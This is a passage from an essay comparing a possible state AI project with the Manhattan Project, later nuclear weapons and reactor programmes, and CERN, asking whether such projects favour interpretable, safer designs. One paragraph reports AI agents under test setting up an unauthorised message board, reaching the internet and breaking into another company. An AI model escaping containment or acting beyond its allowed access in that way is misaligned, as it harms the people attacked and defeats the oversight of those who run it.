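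Los Alamos gave the gun design priority because engineers had long experience with guns and expected the design to work with both uranium and plutonium. Oppenheimer put a small group on implosion in case the plutonium gun failed.

In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its rate of "spontaneous fission", in which atoms split on their own and release stray neutrons, was five times that of earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the gun has fully joined the two pieces of plutonium, and the bomb then blows itself apart with little force. To take an invented figure, if the old rate gave the gun a 50 per cent chance of closing in time, five times that rate would give it a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The gun was already near its maximum firing speed, and nobody had a practical way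 to remove the impurity responsible. By July the scientists had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks, although the project had spent far more effort on the gun and its staff had expertise in that design. This is some evidence that a state project could leave its paradigm. However, the physicists had a clear measurement showing that the gun could not work with plutonium, and Groves had a plutonium plant that would be useless without a new design. Developers of a neural network that usually behaves well have no comparable measurement that rules out their design.

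Implosion was much harder to understand. The inward squeeze had to be almost perfectly even, and early experiments with metal cylinders produced jets that shot ahead of the rest. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that his colleagues did not fully trust the calculations, so they chose a simplified design they had more confidence in over the most efficient one. The simplified design used a solid ball of plutonium instead of a hollow shell. Even under a severe deadline, the project gave up some performance for a design whose behaviour it could predict, because it wanted to be sure the bomb would explode.

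Enough doubt remained that Oppenheimer asked for a full test. Groves was reluctant to use up scarce plutonium, but he agreed. The Trinity test on 16 July 1945 released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

The United States dropped the uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without a full nuclear test. Its designers trusted it, and a test would have used up two months of uranium production. The bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, more than twice the minimum for its design. By Ord's estimate, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The government therefore paid for the better-understood bomb even though it was more wasteful, but it also paid for the less-understood plutonium bomb and used both within three days.

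### Dangers the physicists could calculate

In the summer of 1942, Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing more heat and igniting the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos.

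The best-known written version of the atmospheric ignition calculation is a Los Alamos National Laboratory report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, the year after Trinity, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The report compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen would add energy to a mass of hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. The fire can spread only if the first rate exceeds the second.

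Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, every pair of nuclei that touched would react. They also assumed that the energy released would stay where it appeared and keep the air hot. Even so, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin narrowed when the air was extremely hot, which they called disquieting. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and at that size another effect would remove energy even faster. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

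Compton reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing in the report that could produce such a number, and Bethe thought Compton had made it up. If Compton meant the threshold, he was willing to accept roughly 7,000 expected deaths among the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, almost none of whom had a say in the decision. That figure doesn't count future generations.

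According to the same interview, Compton thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. In terms of the earlier inequality, he considered the loss so great that no rival could justify the risk. The project did not have to act on this principle, because the calculation showed that the risk was low enough to proceed.

Ord accepts that the team took the danger seriously but criticises how it checked its calculation. Secrecy ruled out outside reviewers, and the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He suggests that a second team could have done the calculation independently and a third could have argued for stopping. He does not dispute the physics, but even excellent physicists can be confident and wrong. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb by a factor of three.

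The laboratory was less careful with a danger it understood better. Physicists stacked neutron-reflecting material around plutonium by hand to find out how close it was to critical mass. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto such a stack, and the burst of radiation killed him within a month. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell over the same plutonium core when the screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory then switched to remote handling.

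Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* points out that state control of nuclear technology did not prevent accidents. Germany had surrendered and Japan had announced its surrender before the first of the two fatal accidents, so neither man was racing an enemy. Both also knew what would happen if the material came too close together. The laboratory had the time and the theory to make a safer method possible, but it adopted one only after the two deaths.

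### After the German threat ended

German scientists had worked on fission, but their government never committed heavily to building a bomb. The Allies knew little about this for most of the war, and Ord finds it surprising that they did so little spying on the programme they feared most. According to the Department of Energy (2010), those fears ended in 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing troops, investigated German research. In December 1944, the American agent Moe Berg attended a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and was prepared to kill him. War on the Rocks reports that Berg did not do so because he heard nothing to suggest a German bomb.

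Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project only because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of the year. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

Rotblat later recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their predictions were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared that leaving would harm their careers. He also remembered Groves saying, months before the German threat ended, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

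The Manhattan Project went faster after it lost its rival, whereas in the earlier model such a project should accept longer delays. The laboratory froze the implosion design around the end of February 1945, and Lenfle describes increasing pressure from then until August.

There were reasons besides momentum to finish the bomb. The war with Japan continued, and people were dying every month. The government had spent more than half of the money in 1944 alone, and the big plants were running or nearly ready, so finishing would cost little compared with what had already been spent. Even leaders who ignored sunk costs could still have decided to go on. But there is also evidence of worse reasoning. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping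 the bomb, and is unsure only whether it came from a sunk-cost mistake, vanity or electoral politics.

Fear of Germany seems to have mattered most at the beginning of the project, when it brought in the people and money and set the pace. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) doubts that the scientists would have joined so eagerly if they had known that no other country had a serious programme. Lenfle thinks that managers with more time would have done more basic research before building anything, and that the bomb would have come years later. That would have given the centrifuge a better chance. Once the plants and the laboratory existed, removing that fear changed very little.

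This suggests that timing matters for AI. A government that ended a race before its project had chosen a design might get the slower, more exploratory programme that Lenfle describes. If the race ended when a powerful opaque model was six months from completion, the project's leaders would have many reasons to finish it. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that scientists have great influence and therefore responsibility. The history supports this better for 1939, when Szilard helped win President Roosevelt's attention, than for 1944, when one physicist left and the work continued.

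### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Manhattan Project never had to choose between an opaque design and an interpretable one, because physicists could explain how both bombs worked. In April 1943, more than two years before the first bomb exploded, new arrivals at Los Alamos heard lectures, recorded by Serber and Condon (1943), on the energy released by each splitting atom and the theory of the weapon.

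The theory had large gaps at first. In October 1942, the scientists told Groves that they knew how much material a bomb would need only to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer preparing for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. But the scientists knew what to measure, and *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) traces the calculations of critical mass as measurements improved. By the spring of 1944, measurements had also shown that a bomb made of uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen, would be inefficient, so the laboratory gave it low priority without having to build one.

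AI developers can predict much less about their systems. They can forecast fairly well how a larger network's average error will fall, but they often have to train the network to find out what it can do. They also could not easily copy the method of the atmosphere report. Konopinski and his colleagues could deliberately overestimate the danger because physics gave them an upper limit on how often nuclei react and how much energy each reaction releases. Nobody knows the corresponding limits for the harm a network might do, so a project could not reassure itself about an opaque model as quickly as Compton's physicists reassured themselves about the atmosphere. An interpretable design might supply some of these limits, which is a reason for a project to want one.

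Rebecca Gibbons, a critic of the comparison, is more concerned with who controls the technology. She accepts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that the analogy usefully warns against leaving enormous decisions to one person. But an American president who can order a nuclear strike has at least won an election and can be removed from office, whereas the heads of AI companies answer to investors. The wartime project does not fully match either case, because an elected government ran it but hid it from voters.

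Gibbons also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which the American military aims to keep safe, secure and under control, a goal it calls "surety". States guard their weapons closely, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as they can. Even a company that wants to contain a model may fail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in a closed environment when the agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found a way onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Unlike a stored bomb, AI agents can find their own way out of containment. A state project could avoid the commercial pressure to distribute its models, but it would still have to contain them.

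Secrecy would not necessarily protect a state project's lead over a foreign rival. Soviet spies obtained the details of the implosion bomb from inside Los Alamos. Ord estimates that key ideas from an equally well-guarded AI project would leak within about two months to two years. If so, the state project could not count on a long head start to develop a different design.

Ord himself warns against using the bomb as a guide to AI, because AI is not a weapon and the world is not in a total war. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects more broadly that people reach for historical analogies in uncertain times because the stories they choose end reassuringly. The Manhattan Project's story is reassuring in one respect unrelated to safety, because the project had a clear finish when a successful test showed its leaders that the design was good enough.

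An AI project would have no such point at which to stop, and its models might be compared with commercial ones. If companies had been selling better bombs every few months in 1945, Groves would have found it harder to justify the crude uranium gun or the simplified plutonium core, however much his physicists trusted them. A state AI project that left private developers in business would face that comparison from the start, even if it never sold anything. If it absorbed them all, only foreign models would be left to compare it with.

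## Nuclear weapons and reactors after 1945

In 1946 Congress gave the American government a monopoly on nuclear weapons and the materials for them. No company could compete with the government's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and for three years no other country had a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, much sooner than Western experts had expected. Three years later the American government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with Los Alamos.

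### A competitor inside the monopoly

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's official history (2022), Edward Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence wanted a second laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing hydrogen nuclei. In the traditional account, Teller forced the idea on a reluctant Oppenheimer.

*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker 1993) adds a less dramatic cause, which is that a site and physicists were already available. Lawrence had wanted to make bomb materials with a giant particle accelerator because most known uranium lay abroad. The machine was too big for his Berkeley laboratory, so he put it on a disused naval air station at Livermore. Prospectors then found plenty of uranium in the American West, which removed a main reason for the accelerator, but the site was already in use. Young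 Berkeley physicists had also prepared a successful experiment there for a 1951 nuclear test. Oppenheimer and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, later testified that they changed their minds about a second laboratory partly because these physicists were available.

The government told Livermore to pursue designs deliberately different from those of Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Livermore's first two bombs, tested in 1953, used uranium hydride, which Los Alamos had given low priority during the war, and both fizzled. A monopoly can therefore fund different designs, including ideas that its established experts have put aside.

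However, the two laboratories had the same customer. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on their rivalry, traces their strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. The armed services wanted powerful, light warheads, so the laboratories mostly competed to supply them. For the rivalry to favour safer designs, Livermore would have had to serve a customer that valued safety or understanding more highly. Similarly, if an AI project set up one team to build opaque models and another to build interpretable ones, their rivalry would favour interpretable models only if the second team served a customer that valued safety or understanding more highly.

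### Why the Navy did without a safer explosive

Implosion bombs contain conventional explosives, which can go off if the aircraft carrying them crashes or catches fire. Even without a nuclear explosion, the blast could do serious harm by scattering plutonium dust over about 100 square kilometres.

In the 1970s the laboratories developed "insensitive" high explosive, which is much harder to set off. Conventional high explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 to 1,300. But it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be larger and heavier.

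In 1983 the government decided not to use the safer explosive in the W88, the new warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. Three physicists led by Sidney Drell examined that decision in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The Navy wanted the missile to reach its full range with eight W88s on board. With the safer explosive, the Navy would have had to accept a modestly weaker explosion from each warhead, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight.

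Officials also thought the safer explosive would reduce the risk very little, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. The safer warhead was roughly 88 to 90 per cent as useful as the alternative. If officials had expected it to reduce the chance of a disaster from, say, 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, then by the earlier inequality they should have refused to give up more than about 0.1 per cent of the missile's usefulness.

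Drell's panel was less sure that the difference was small. To save space, the designers had placed the warheads around the third-stage rocket motor instead of on top of it, and had filled that motor with a propellant that could detonate. If a crane dropped the missile during loading, the motor might explode and set off the warheads' explosives. A safer propellant would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, insisted the W88 was safe when properly deployed and met all current standards.

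Military performance decided the matter. The panel expected arms-control treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, and calculated that a safer Trident with fewer warheads could fly further than the existing one. A lower warhead target could therefore have made the safer design acceptable. Giving the Defense Department less power could also have done so, since it held two of the three seats on the council that oversaw nuclear weapons. The panel wanted the Energy Department's member to chair the council on safety questions, and wanted a weapon to be presumed unsafe until its designers proved it safe.

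With the W88, the government rejected safety measures that would have reduced performance. It was also slow to adopt a safety system that the panel called relatively simple and inexpensive, which suggests that a state project may neglect safety for reasons other than performance. The system has two switches that keep electricity away from the detonators. One closes only on a coded instruction, and the other only when the weapon moves as it would in a real flight. If an accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating each switch, and the two failed independently, the chance of defeating both would be one in a million. A government laboratory developed the system in 1972, and the first bomb with it entered service in 1977. By the start of 1990, only 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had it.

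The programme had given priority to building new weapons over repairing old ones. Experts had warned since 1974 about one missile that lacked the switches and sat on bombers ready for take-off, but the Air Force removed it from those bombers only in 1990, after the problem became public. A project without competitors may likewise leave out a concept module like Steerling's because nobody in charge has made it a priority, even if the module requires as few extra resources as Guide Labs calculates.

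### When testing stopped

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month pause, after which it would allow a limited number of tests, mainly to improve safety. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993, and none of those tests took place.

Until then, designers who doubted a calculation could check it by exploding a weapon, which the country had done more than 1,000 times. Without tests, the laboratories had to judge from theory and smaller experiments whether ageing warheads would still work. The government funded this through a programme called stockpile stewardship, which by the late 1990s cost about $4.5 billion a year, including maintenance of the weapons. The programme paid for some of the world's fastest computers to simulate explosions, X-ray machines to photograph imploding models of warheads, and a giant laser at Livermore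 to create conditions like those inside a hydrogen bomb.

The laboratories also began to express their confidence as a ratio:

confidence ratio = M / U

M is the margin, the amount by which a weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and U is the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose the first stage of a hydrogen bomb must release 5 units of energy to set off the second, and scientists expect it to release 7, give or take 0.8. The margin is 2, so the ratio M/U is 2.5. If the uncertainty grew to 2.5, the ratio would fall to 0.8, and the scientists could no longer be confident that the bomb would work, even though their best estimate had not changed. Under this measure, understanding the weapon better counts as an improvement even if the weapon stays the same, because it reduces U.

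This change matters for AI mainly because of when it happened. By 1992 the weapons programme had been a state monopoly for 46 years, and the lack of competition had not been enough to make the government pay for this kind of understanding. It began to do so on a large scale when it stopped nuclear testing, which had been the quickest way to find out whether a design worked.

Other causes contributed too. The Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, so the armed services no longer needed a regular supply of new warheads. Some of the new understanding came before the ban. In the late 1980s, faster computers allowed scientists to simulate accidents in three dimensions instead of two. They found that the older calculations had sometimes been misleading, and that some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than anyone had thought. Drell's panel was already asking for more such research in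 1990. Still, the end of the Cold War alone would more likely have led to fewer tests and smaller budgets. The ban better explains why so much money went into simulation and experiment.

It also changed the relationship between the two laboratories. In an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a Livermore official says the laboratories cannot test their ideas as they once could, so they review each other's work, which makes their partnership more important. The government kept two independent groups of experts, who now had a new reason to look for each other's mistakes.

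The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on training larger models, since developers find out what a bigger network can do by training it. Under such a limit, a project would have more reason to study the models it already had. Banning tests of finished models would make no sense, since those tests do little harm and are a main source of evidence about safety.

But stewardship supports only half of the claim about interpretable designs, because the government used it to understand its old weapons, not to replace them. In 1991 experts estimated that putting modern safety features into the warheads of three missiles, including Trident II, would take 10 to 20 nuclear tests. The test ban therefore made it harder to build a safer version of the W88, a Trident II warhead. When the government began producing refurbished W88s in 2021, it replaced their ageing conventional explosive with new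 explosive of the same type.

The laboratories did try to design a better-understood weapon under the ban. From 2005 they competed to produce the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would have been heavier than the extremely light Cold War warheads to allow larger margins and insensitive explosive. In 2007 the government chose Livermore's version, partly because it stayed close to a design the laboratory had tested before 1992. Congress then refused to pay for it. One reason was that stewardship research had shown that the plutonium in existing warheads would last at least 85 years, much longer than many had feared. Post-hoc interpretability could similarly weaken the case for interpretable designs if it made opaque AI look safe enough.

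A limit on training could have the same mixed effect on AI. Unless it made an exception for interpretable designs, a strict limit would prevent developers from replacing existing opaque models with anything that needs training from scratch, such as a sparse network. Research on the existing models might also yield less than stewardship did, because bomb scientists could combine their test records with a mature theory.

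### Rickover's reactors

The American programme to build nuclear submarines was also urgent, but it used a conservative design. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led it from the late 1940s, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he controlled both sides of most decisions. To save time, he had a full-size reactor built on land in Idaho while a shipyard was building the submarine Nautilus, which first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955.

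Rickover cooled its reactor with ordinary water, kept under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Engineers had long experience with water, and it also made the reactor stable. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 atoms more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a "moderator", a material that slows neutrons down. In Rickover's reactor, the water was both coolant and moderator. If it got too hot, it expanded and slowed fewer neutrons, which weakened the chain reaction without anyone having to act.

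He also had a second submarine, the Seawolf, built with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Sodium carries heat very well and can run hotter than water, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water. After leaks in the steam system, the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. Rickover therefore tried an alternative at full size before settling on the design that was easier to run and repair.

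Personal authority seems to explain why Rickover was more cautious than the officials who accepted the W88's explosive. He ran the programme for more than 30 years and would still be in charge if a reactor failed at sea, but they were not in that position. An AI project whose leader expected to answer for its systems for decades might be equally cautious. But water-cooled reactors were also the quickest way to a working submarine, so Rickover didn't have to choose between caution and speed. His record would be a much better test if sodium reactors had been small enough to fit in a hull.

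The Navy's choice also shaped civilian nuclear power. Rickover's team used its experience to build the country's first large civilian nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that reactors cooled with ordinary water won largely because the Navy had adopted them early and developed them heavily, although many considered other types better. Each power company's order then added to the design's lead, which is the kind of lock-in Arthur described.

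A submarine needs a compact reactor much more than a power station does. Civilian plants also grew to many times the size of Shippingport, which made them harder to keep safe because they had more trouble removing the heat that radioactive material keeps producing after the chain reaction stops. That heat partly melted the fuel in a pressurised-water reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. Another reactor type could probably have become the standard only if governments had developed it at full scale before power companies began ordering. Similarly, companies might later adopt whichever AI design a state project had spent the most on, which could be an interpretable one.

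### The Soviet RBMK

The Soviet state had no commercial competitors when it chose the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a Soviet commission's history of the decision. Planners compared three designs for the site: a gas-cooled reactor, a pressurised-water reactor called the VVER, and the RBMK, which used water for cooling and graphite as the moderator. The RBMK came last on engineering and economic grounds. In 1968 two ministries chose the gas-cooled design, but nine months later they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get.

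In 1966 the Soviet government ordered 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1977, eight of them from RBMKs. Only one Soviet factory could make the VVER's huge steel pressure vessel, whereas workers could assemble an RBMK largely on site, and its designers had experience with similar reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Some engineers considered the RBMK safer, because its fuel sat in many separate channels and an accident seemed unlikely to affect them all. The decision was reasonable for someone who had to meet the target. It also shows how a state project can pick the option that looks worst on paper because the supply chain for it already exists. A merged AI project would be in the same position with its chips and data centres.

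The RBMK lacked the natural stability of Rickover's design. Graphite slowed its neutrons, and its cooling water absorbed some of them. If the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so the chain reaction could speed up and make more steam. This effect was harmless with fresh fuel and enough neutron-absorbing material in the core, but it became dangerous as the fuel aged and operators removed the absorbers. A reactor stays controllable because a small share of its neutrons appear with a delay of up to about a minute. Once the reaction can grow without those neutrons, its power can multiply within a second. In an RBMK with well-used fuel, losing all the water could have four or five times the effect needed to cross that limit. The designers accepted this because they wanted more energy from each load of fuel.

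The emergency shutdown also had a flaw. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below its neutron-absorbing section, with water beneath the graphite. When a fully raised rod began to drop, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. Pressing the emergency button could therefore make things worse, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

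People in the programme knew about both problems. Measurements from 1973 onwards had shown the effect of steam, and an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had pointed to the same weakness. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rod problem in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to change the rods, but didn't change them. Nobody told Chernobyl's operators why the Leningrad accident had happened. At a meeting in Vienna after the disaster, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the rods. Western analysts worked out the flaw themselves, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

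The IAEA advisers had accepted the Soviet explanation in 1986, but in 1992 they shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design, though they were not certain what had started the final surge. They still criticised the operators for improvising changes to a test while the reactor was in an unsuitable state, and they also blamed regulation that was too weak to resist pressure for production. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator had been part of the same ministry as the reactor's designers, and it approved the plant without a list of the safety rules that the design broke.

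The RBMK's designers could calculate and measure its faults, whereas parts of a neural network are opaque even to its developers. This knowledge did not protect anyone, because the designers kept it from the reactors' operators and no independent body could make the designers act on it. An interpretable AI system in a secret state project could fail in the same way if its inspectors worked for its builders.

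The state would have needed more pressure-vessel factories or a lower target to choose the VVER for Chernobyl. Making the RBMK safer would have required much less. After the accident, engineers added up to 90 absorbers to each core, used more highly enriched fuel, redesigned the control rods, cut their insertion time to 12 seconds and installed a separate set of fast-acting rods. These changes made the reactors more expensive to run but did not require a new design, and engineers had considered some of them necessary before 1986.

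## How CERN chooses its designs

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sells no products. Its 25 member states pay for machines that smash particles together so that physicists can study what comes out. Its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. People who call for a "CERN for AI" often admire this openness, but openness does not make a system interpretable, so this section examines how CERN chooses its designs.

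### Who decides and who pays

Each member state has one vote on the CERN Council and sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists. A simple majority settles most questions, although the Council tries to get close to unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. A new programme needs votes from two-thirds of all members, or 17 of the 25. Contributions depend mainly on national income and total 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, of which Germany pays 20 per cent, Britain 15 per cent and Estonia 0.2 per cent, according to CERN. The nine members that pay least could block a new programme together, though they provide less than 6 per cent of the money.

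Agreement takes time under these rules, and so does the engineering. CERN's main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), took 26 years from its first symposium in 1984 to the start of its research programme in 2010. Engineers needed about ten of those years to develop working magnets. Around 100 companies then made the parts, and four suppliers went bankrupt, as project leader Lyn Evans recalls in CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider*.

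The project's cost also rose, from an estimated 2.8 billion francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. The historians Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb think it survived partly because CERN's leaders never had to defend it in a yearly budget vote. In terms of the earlier inequality, CERN is unusually patient. If patience were enough to make a project choose designs that people can inspect, we would expect CERN to choose them.

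### The tunnel that set the energy

CERN put the LHC in the tunnel of an earlier machine, the Large Electron Positron collider (LEP), which started up in 1989. The tunnel is 27 kilometres around, and magnets have to bend the beams to keep them inside it. For protons travelling close to the speed of light, the rule is roughly

beam energy = 0.3 × magnetic field × bending radius

with the energy in trillions of electronvolts (TeV), the field in tesla and the radius in kilometres. Bending magnets fill about two-thirds of the LHC's ring, which gives a bending radius of about 2.8 kilometres. The final design has a field of 8.3 tesla and therefore an energy of 7 TeV per beam, as Evans, in *LHC Accelerator Physics and Technology Challenges*, sets out. Since the tunnel fixed the radius, only stronger magnets could have raised the energy. Brianti and Potter (1992), in *The Large Hadron Collider*,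 were still hoping for 9.5 tesla and 7.7 TeV.

The Americans were planning a much larger machine in Texas, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), with a ring of about 87 kilometres and 20 TeV per beam. To match that energy in the LEP tunnel, CERN would have needed magnets of about 24 tesla, more than twice the 10 tesla its engineers were trying to reach. The engineers partly made up for the lower energy with a very high collision rate, which produces more of the rare events physicists look for. This required two intense proton beams. The tunnel had little room for two separate rings of magnets, so the engineers put both beam pipes inside the same magnets, which also saved around 30 per cent of the cost.

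The old tunnel therefore determined much of the new machine, but CERN had planned for this. Herwig Schopper, who ran the laboratory while it was building LEP, says in slides hosted by CERN that the laboratory chose the size of LEP's tunnel with the LHC in mind. An AI project could also buy chips that suit more than one design, if it thought about switching before ordering.

CERN also closed LEP, an accelerator that still worked, to make room for the LHC, after its director-general had persuaded a reluctant physics community. Brianti and Potter had expected the two machines to run alternately, and in 1996 CERN still planned to reinstall LEP's lighter magnets above the new ones, according to Europhysics News (1996). So a public laboratory can abandon working equipment for something better. But CERN kept the tunnel, the smaller accelerators that feed it and its staff's skills, which made this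 switch much easier than a change of paradigm.

### Rivals across the Atlantic

CERN has had scientific rivals, though it has no market rivals. In 1983 its physicists discovered the W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force, after converting an existing accelerator to collide protons with antiprotons. The New York Times ran an editorial titled "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero", which Schopper mentions in his slides for CERN.

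Riordan and colleagues write that the perceived European threat to American leadership helped make the SSC a national project instead of an international one. The Americans chose a very high energy and a new site, where they had to assemble everything from scratch, including the management. Costs rose, few foreign partners contributed, and Congress cancelled the project in 1993. CERN felt the rivalry too. An early workshop report in CERN Courier said that CERN had to push for the highest energy the LHC's tunnel allowed if the machine was to be competitive.

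The SSC's cancellation removed CERN's main rival before the Council had approved the LHC, so the Council could still have asked for a different machine. Instead it approved the existing design in 1994, to be built in two stages because money was short. The cancellation made this plan easier to pay for. CERN then raised funds from countries outside Europe, including some that had backed the SSC, and in 1996 the Council agreed to build the full machine in one stage.

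Competition with the SSC had already shaped the design, and prototype magnets were working by 1994. The American laboratory Fermilab also had a smaller collider that might find the Higgs boson, the particle CERN most wanted to discover. But physicists also wanted high energies for scientific reasons, which remained after the SSC was cancelled. CERN is now considering a ring of about 90 kilometres, which Germany has called unaffordable at roughly $17 billion.

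### Where CERN pays for checking

CERN spends a lot of money to make its results trustworthy. It dug large caverns on opposite sides of the LHC for two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. The detectors use different magnet systems, and separate teams run them and analyse the data. If each team had a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a particular false signal, and their errors were independent, both would report it only once in 10,000 cases. In July 2012 both teams announced that they had found the Higgs boson.

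A second detector also collects more data, so checking is only part of what CERN pays for. A second detector also doesn't rule out every false alarm. In December 2015 both teams saw hints of the same new particle, but the hints vanished when they collected data from more collisions. The teams had published their methods and results, so other physicists could follow what had happened.

CERN spends much of this money because its users are physicists, who have little use for a discovery they cannot trust. They want reliable evidence and get a second detector, whereas the Navy put the range of its missiles first.

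CERN also had to persuade the public that the collider would not destroy the Earth. Some people feared that it might create microscopic black holes, or "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Safety reviews in 2003 and 2008 found no danger. Their main argument was that nature already produces such collisions when cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the atmosphere. For a cosmic-ray proton that strikes a proton at rest, the energy available in the collision is

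collision energy = √(2 × cosmic-ray energy × proton mass)

The proton's mass is equivalent to about 0.00094 TeV, so a cosmic ray of 100,000 TeV hitting a stationary proton has a collision energy of about 14 TeV, the same as two LHC beams meeting head-on. The 2008 review estimated that enough such cosmic rays had hit the Earth to equal about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes.

That argument has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates moves at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a black hole from a head-on collision could be slow enough to stay. The 2008 review addressed this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Cosmic rays have bombarded these stars for a very long time, and many of the stars still exist.

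Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that a tiny calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. To take invented numbers, suppose a review puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is wrong, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the review's figure. The argument from dense stars makes a serious error less likely because it relies on observation as well as theory. But most of the 2008 reviewers worked at CERN, and a separate team with no stake in the machine would have been a better check. CERN applied a stricter standard to the Higgs boson, which it studied with two detectors.

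### The accident of September 2008

The danger that materialised was an electrical fault. About 10,000 joints carried high currents between the LHC's magnets, and Evans says his team had put the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000 per joint. That implies one failure on average, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one if the joints fail independently. The engineers had tested seven of the ring's eight sectors at full energy but had run out of time to test the last.

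After 24 years of work on the machine, CERN started it in front of the world's cameras on 10 September with a test still to do. Evans had never wanted a public start, but he thought CERN had no choice because of the alarm that the machine might end the world. Nine days later, a joint failed in the eighth sector. The relief valves were too small for the surge in pressure, and about 50 magnets moved out of alignment.

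CERN was more careful after the accident. Repairs and improvements took 14 months, and CERN then ran the collider at about half its design energy for the first few years because engineers did not trust the remaining joints at full current. Fermilab was still looking for the Higgs boson, so this caution risked letting Fermilab find it first. Half the energy turned out to be enough for CERN to find the particle. But the accident had forced the first part of the delay, and the engineers knew which component to distrust.

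### Flare and the move to a single learned model

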